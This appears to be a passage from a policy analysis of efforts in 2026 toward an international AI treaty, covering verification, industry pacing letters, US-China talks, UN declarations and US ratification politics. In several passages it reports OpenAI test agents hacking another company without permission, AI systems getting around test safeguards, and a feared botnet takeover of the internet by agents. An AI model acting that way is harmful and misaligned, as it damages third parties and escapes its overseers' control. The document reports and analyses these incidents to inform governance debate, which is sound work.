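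A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for a good score. To hide a finished model's abilities, it would have to lie or sell a worse product. Kaplan would therefore combine loss with tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that loss figures are not yet comparable between companies because each calculates them on different data.

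Inspectors would have to test models that the public never sees. In November Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's index, well above the 179.4 scored by Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

### Secrets that inspectors would see

Counting chips and monitoring site entrances reveal little about how a company builds its models, but testing an unreleased model can reveal a great deal. The Chatham House researchers say China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training. That objection matters more as compute thresholds become outdated, because the methods that could replace them need some of that access.

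American companies have similar objections. Chatham House says they have commercial reasons to resist costly rules, including verification, and treat their training data, model designs and safety results as proprietary. They also have security reasons not to disclose their systems' weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, but these would come from independent organisations. Giving a Chinese government inspector the same access would revive American officials' fear of copying.

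Experts from the United States and China can at least discuss verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, examines how far the two governments could cooperate on verification and what they can learn from earlier cooperation. The paper shows that the subject is not taboo among Chinese scholars, but it does not commit either government to admit inspectors.

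### Whether means or will must come first

The argument for developing verification first begins with the US and Chinese governments' uncertainty about each other. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Bessent has already decided that China would continue, but inspectors could help settle Vance's doubt, and in an assurance game a little more confidence can be enough to end the race.

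Verification methods also take time to develop. If a disaster suddenly made governments want a treaty, they could not wait years for engineers to finish testing on-chip monitors. Methods developed for other purposes can also make an unexpected agreement possible, as spy satellites did for limits on missiles.

Others think governments pay for verification only once they want an agreement. After nuclear test-ban talks began, the US government started Project Vela, which spent heavily on seismology to detect underground tests. Better instruments do not guarantee a treaty, because a government that prefers to race can always ask for more certainty than inspectors can provide. Even with better seismology, a complete test ban opened for signature only in 1996.

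Political will seems to be a bigger obstacle than verification to a one- or two-year limit on the largest training runs. The chips involved fill large buildings, which inspectors could monitor with long-established tools such as cameras, gate checks and equipment counts. A halt lasting decades would be harder to check, because nobody has a proven way to verify limits on research or to find the small groups of chips that might eventually be enough for a prohibited training run.

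The United States and China could test the simpler methods without signing a treaty. Each could let the other's inspectors count the chips and monitor the gates at one data centre, with no access to model weights. Engineers would learn from the trial what fails in practice. If either government refused even this limited access, its main objection would probably not be technical.

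## How much political will exists and how much a treaty needs

If the main obstacle to an AI treaty is political, events in the second half of 2026 give some idea of its size. In July the public learned that OpenAI's test agents had hacked another company. Nobody died and the damage was small, so the incident came close to the warning shot that some treaty advocates had hoped for. Since then AI researchers, company heads and governments have called for slower development, promised more testing and agreed to warn each other of accidents, but nobody has agreed to limit what a laboratory may build.

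### What the laboratories asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reported 1,324 signatures. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at a rival laboratory. The signers saw a "real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

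The signers wanted governments to create a way to slow or stop AI development. They did not say how it would work or ask anyone to use it yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government was already restricting the companies' models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, and Pachocki favoured coordinating to slow down where laboratories needed time to build confidence in their safeguards. Neither company paused, apart from short halts after its own incidents. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among American developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down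 alone. Competing states have much the same problem.

The hack does not fully explain the letter. Its signers worried mainly about AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic had already written about in June, and they may have started organising before OpenAI's disclosure. The hack more clearly influenced Amodei, who cited it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in mid-September, as one of two reasons he now wanted AI companies to slow down. The other was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

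Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would help, because the law makes some coordination between competitors difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The plan would not halt training, and Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger.

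Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, responded favourably. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the heads of Nvidia and Meta still wanted to continue at full speed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

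In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. This partly answers Karpf, since the law would bind Anthropic too. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and his plan for coordinating with China keeps American export controls in place. Amodei, the industry's best-known supporter of pacing, would therefore reject the halt in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and Chinese officials would probably reject his terms.

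### What Washington did at home

The toughest federal action of the year, the temporary suspension of two Anthropic models in June, came before the public knew about the hack. Officials acted because of what the models could do, without waiting for an accident. Because they had few published rules to follow, the suspension is stronger evidence that the government is willing to use emergency powers than that it wants a treaty.

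After the hack, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. When the Center for American Progress wrote its report in September, it was unclear whether the federal government was also investigating. Members of Congress and outside groups also pressed the administration to publish its framework for approving models, and some plaintiffs sued for its release. Investigators can compel a company to answer questions and punish it for breaking existing law, but they cannot create a new limit on training, let alone one that applies in China.

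On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

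The accord may still matter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, and Amodei thinks it encourages other companies to admit evaluators, as Anthropic has. If Congress required the audits, American officials would have an answer to Beijing's demand that the United States regulate its own companies first. But the audits would check how carefully a company works and would not limit what it may train.

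### The speeches at the United Nations

Governments' most open response to the hack came at the UN General Assembly. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with the leaders or foreign ministers of 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The signers cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real-world systems without permission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

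The declaration's signers also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. This somewhat resembles Scholefield and colleagues' treaty with a trigger, but crossing the threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a pause, and the signers only asked states to explore the idea.

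The original signers included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, so interest in international oversight extends well beyond Europe. Others joined within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September, and Aguirre counted 22 soon afterwards. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signers host few of the laboratories a treaty would need to restrain, and most would give up little by accepting a limit on frontier training.

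The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The speakers included the heads of the company whose agents had carried out the attack and the company they had attacked, and neither requested a ban.

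### What Trump and Xi agreed

Days after rejecting international governance of AI at the UN, Trump reached an agreement on AI with Xi Jinping at a three-day summit in Washington. They announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kratsios had rejected centralised international control, not talks between sovereign governments.

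Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. This gap is important because a government that relied on its companies might have nothing to report until the worst was over. OpenAI needed more than a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report would have to cover early signs of trouble, such as agents that reach the internet without permission, and each government would need a way to get that information from its laboratories.

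ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced "no major breakthroughs" and that China's one-page statement on it gave few details. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable than the two leaders' personal diplomacy alone could.

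The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for these talks. It expected no treaty, and none of the five would have capped development. Even so, the two governments adopted only the first and a weaker version of the third:

| Proposed step | What the two governments had announced by early December |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed, without a public list of the incidents it covers |
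| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no public mandate to discuss pacing |
| A joint commitment to publish research on alignment and control | Nothing, although Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices |
| A joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control | Separate statements on the summit as a whole |

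The channel is useful after something has gone wrong, but the missing steps would have helped prepare a treaty. A shared definition of a security threat could become the basis for a limit, and a working group on pacing could discuss how to enforce one.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times. After the meeting, he instead announced an agreement on military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,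 Bessent says*, 2026).

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how their understanding would work. The phrase "major military operations" leaves room for autonomous weapons in smaller ones, and an officer who approves an AI's recommendation in two seconds is arguably "involved". President Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but it governs how armed forces use AI and does not restrict the models that companies may build.

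Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that human control of military operations had nothing to do with competition. Beijing had asked for a similar distinction between security and competition in August, but Washington drew it unilaterally and treated chips as a security matter.

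Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Reuters' account of Bessent's plans, the unfinished business for that meeting includes tariff cuts and the tariff truce but no proposal on AI. An AI announcement is still possible, since the two leaders made one at each of their last two meetings. But both were about warning each other or about the use of AI in war, and a limit on development would be a much larger step.

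### Paris and Bridgetown

Other governments tried to go further without the two leading powers. On 9 November, France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. All six except France had signed the declaration in September. Four civil society groups and ten companies also signed the Paris Call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral.

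In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the original signers promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with credible independent evaluation. The strength of that promise depends on the national standards, and the signers did not agree on a level of risk that would oblige a company to stop.

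The French and Canadian governments published slightly different versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's version lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as the urgent priorities. The Canadian version leaves out verification, though this may be only a drafting error. Neither version gives anyone a right to inspect.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and their absence matters more than the number of signers. An evaluation framework could spread through the companies that did sign, since they include OpenAI and Anthropic, which build many of the most capable models. But a company that accepted costly delays under the framework would be competing with Google and Chinese laboratories that had made no commitment.

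At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

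Such a framework could take many forms, and Guterres did not specify a treaty or a limit on development. He was more specific about autonomous weapons, where he wants negotiations on a legally binding instrument. He cannot make governments negotiate, and his term ends this month, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

The Bridgetown summit shows that even governments that take the danger seriously have different priorities. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the summit's formal call to action was for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted all countries to be free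 to develop and use AI as they chose. A treaty that limited who may train frontier models would restrict that freedom, and developing countries would want something in return.

### Talk, pledges and duties

The main responses since July differ greatly in how much they oblige anyone to do:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | Effect on frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees' letter on pacing | Talk | None |
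| By September | State investigations of OpenAI | Enforcement of existing law | No new limit |
| September | Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | Voluntary pledge | More outside scrutiny |
| 21 September | Finnish and Norwegian declaration | Talk | None |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary pledge | None |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary pledge | Audits and internal controls |
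| 9 November | Paris Call | Voluntary pledge | Shared methods of evaluation |
| 16 November | New US limits on China's access to chips | Binding duty | Slows Chinese developers only |
| 19 November | Understanding on military decisions | Voluntary pledge | None |
| 23 November | Guterres's call for a framework | Talk | None |

The United States imposed the only new binding duty in the table, and did so to slow its rival. No government has promised another that it will limit the size of training runs, the abilities of models, the number of chips in a data centre or the use of AI to automate AI research. Nor has any promised another that it will stop its companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models.

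The pledges could still lead to a treaty, since the incident channel is an early step on Scher and colleagues' path to one. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to adopt two binding conventions. The United States and China agreed on their AI channel in about two months, with no deaths to prompt them, but neither has published a legal text.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the hack. The two governments had discussed keeping powerful models from terrorists in May, and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in June. But the September declaration referred directly to such incidents, and Amodei says the hack helped change his mind. The hack probably brought forward measures that some governments and companies already favoured, and it made loss of control a normal subject of discussion among heads of government. It did not persuade either leading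 power to accept a limit it had previously opposed.

### What ratification would take

A US president must want a treaty enough to negotiate one, and Trump has rejected the idea of an international scheme. If he or a successor signed a treaty, the Constitution would require the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 took part. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need substantial support from both parties.

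The Senate's vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how high this barrier is. President Clinton signed the treaty in 1996. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it, 51 voted against and one voted "present", which left it 19 votes short. Opponents argued that other countries could conceal small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing weapons. Both arguments would be stronger against an AI treaty, because a small training run is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, and the United States would give up more by accepting a ceiling on AI than by banning tests it had already stopped.

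Senators sometimes accept intrusive arms control. In 1997 they approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, even though it lets international inspectors into private American factories. The main association of American chemical manufacturers helped by supporting the convention, partly because its members would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out. AI companies that wanted a treaty could similarly reassure senators who worried about commercial secrets.

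A president could avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement. Some of these need a simple majority in both houses of Congress, although opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Congress approved the first American–Soviet limits on missile launchers this way in 1972. Other agreements rest on the president's authority alone, but American law forbids a president to limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would have to argue about whether a general-purpose AI model counts as an armament.

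An agreement that depends on one president is also easy for the next to abandon. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. A Chinese government that had closed data centres in return for an American promise would want more assurance that the promise would last. Even a treaty would provide only some assurance, since presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush did so in 2002 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

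The limits would also have to bind private companies. A president can promise China that no American laboratory will exceed them, but would generally need an act of Congress to enforce that promise. The June order against Anthropic shows that export controls can keep a model off the market temporarily, but they would be a weak basis for a lasting limit on training inside the United States because they regulate what foreigners may obtain. A domestic law like the one Amodei proposes could therefore put in place much of what a treaty would require before one is agreed, and it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate instead of the 67 needed for a treaty.

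In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leadership makes the decision. Xi Jinping could probably commit the country faster than any American president could, because he has no opposition party to win over. But a Chinese promise is also harder to trust, since no independent court or legislature could hold the leadership to it. Other countries would have to rely on inspections instead, and these are the part of a treaty that Beijing has the most reason to resist.

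### What voters want

Polls suggest that American voters are not the obstacle. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it had proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

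The two surveys agree even though their sponsors wanted different things, which is reassuring. But both predate the July hack, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind. People who tell a pollster that AI should be safe may not support a treaty under which Chinese inspectors visit American data centres, and opponents would publicise the inspections widely.

Voters also have to care enough to punish a politician who ignores them. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 the most common answers were the government itself, immigration and the economy. A senator could oppose an AI treaty without much fear of losing an election over it. The test ban treaty failed even though polls in 1999 found that around four in five Americans supported it.

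Trippenbach and colleagues' research on jobs, relationships and mental health suggests that public pressure might grow over issues other than extinction. That pressure could produce strict domestic rules but no treaty.

### What the industry spends

AI companies are lobbying the US government much more than before. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million in 2024.

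Money for elections now exceeds these sums. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of political committees called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

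Most of this money was spent on domestic questions, such as whether states may regulate AI. None of it was spent mainly on an AI treaty, because no such treaty has been before the Senate. Still, an industry that spends so much to shape state laws would probably spend more to influence a treaty that capped its largest projects. It would also need fewer senators on its side, since 34 can block a treaty, while blocking an ordinary bill usually takes 41.

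Companies' differing interests make the outcome less predictable. Anthropic and OpenAI, like DuPont in the ozone talks, have reason to prefer a limit that binds everyone over a delay that only they observe. Nvidia has less reason to agree, since it sells the chips that most proposals would restrict. Companies preparing to sell shares would also have to explain to investors why slower progress was worth the lost revenue.

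### How well the four views predicted the response

Strategists who expected rivalry to prevent restraint were largely right. Since July, the United States and China have accepted only measures that barely set them back in the race, and the United States tightened its chip controls the same week it announced an understanding with China. But the strongest version of this view, that rivals cannot cooperate on AI at all, was wrong. Bessent, who had said that nobody could pause because China would not, helped negotiate the incident channel.

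The Chatham House researchers were right that attention would rise but binding rules would not follow without a serious crisis. The July hack was a weak test of the rest of their theory because it did not meet their conditions. It harmed American companies but left China largely untouched, and experts still dispute whether bad security or misaligned models were mainly to blame. Soares's pessimism about warning shots looks partly justified, though he might not have expected the heads of two leading laboratories to support pacing within weeks. If a larger incident happened now, governments would already have a channel, a dialogue and a few partly written standards.

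Critics who consider extinction too speculative made fewer predictions about governments. Companies and governments have promised audits, incident reports and independent testing, among other things, and Kapoor and Narayanan would recommend much of this anyway. The White House accord is some evidence for the suspicion that the industry's warnings would lead to self-regulation. But 20 governments took loss of control seriously enough to ask for an international institution, and Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a law that would slow his own company.

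Advocates of an early treaty can take some encouragement from governments having acted before anyone died, but less from the result. Four and a half months is too short to conclude that a treaty is impossible, since diplomats took a decade to get from Ireland's first proposal to the NPT. But these advocates believe the world may have only a few years, so a response at the usual speed of diplomacy would be a failure by their own standard.
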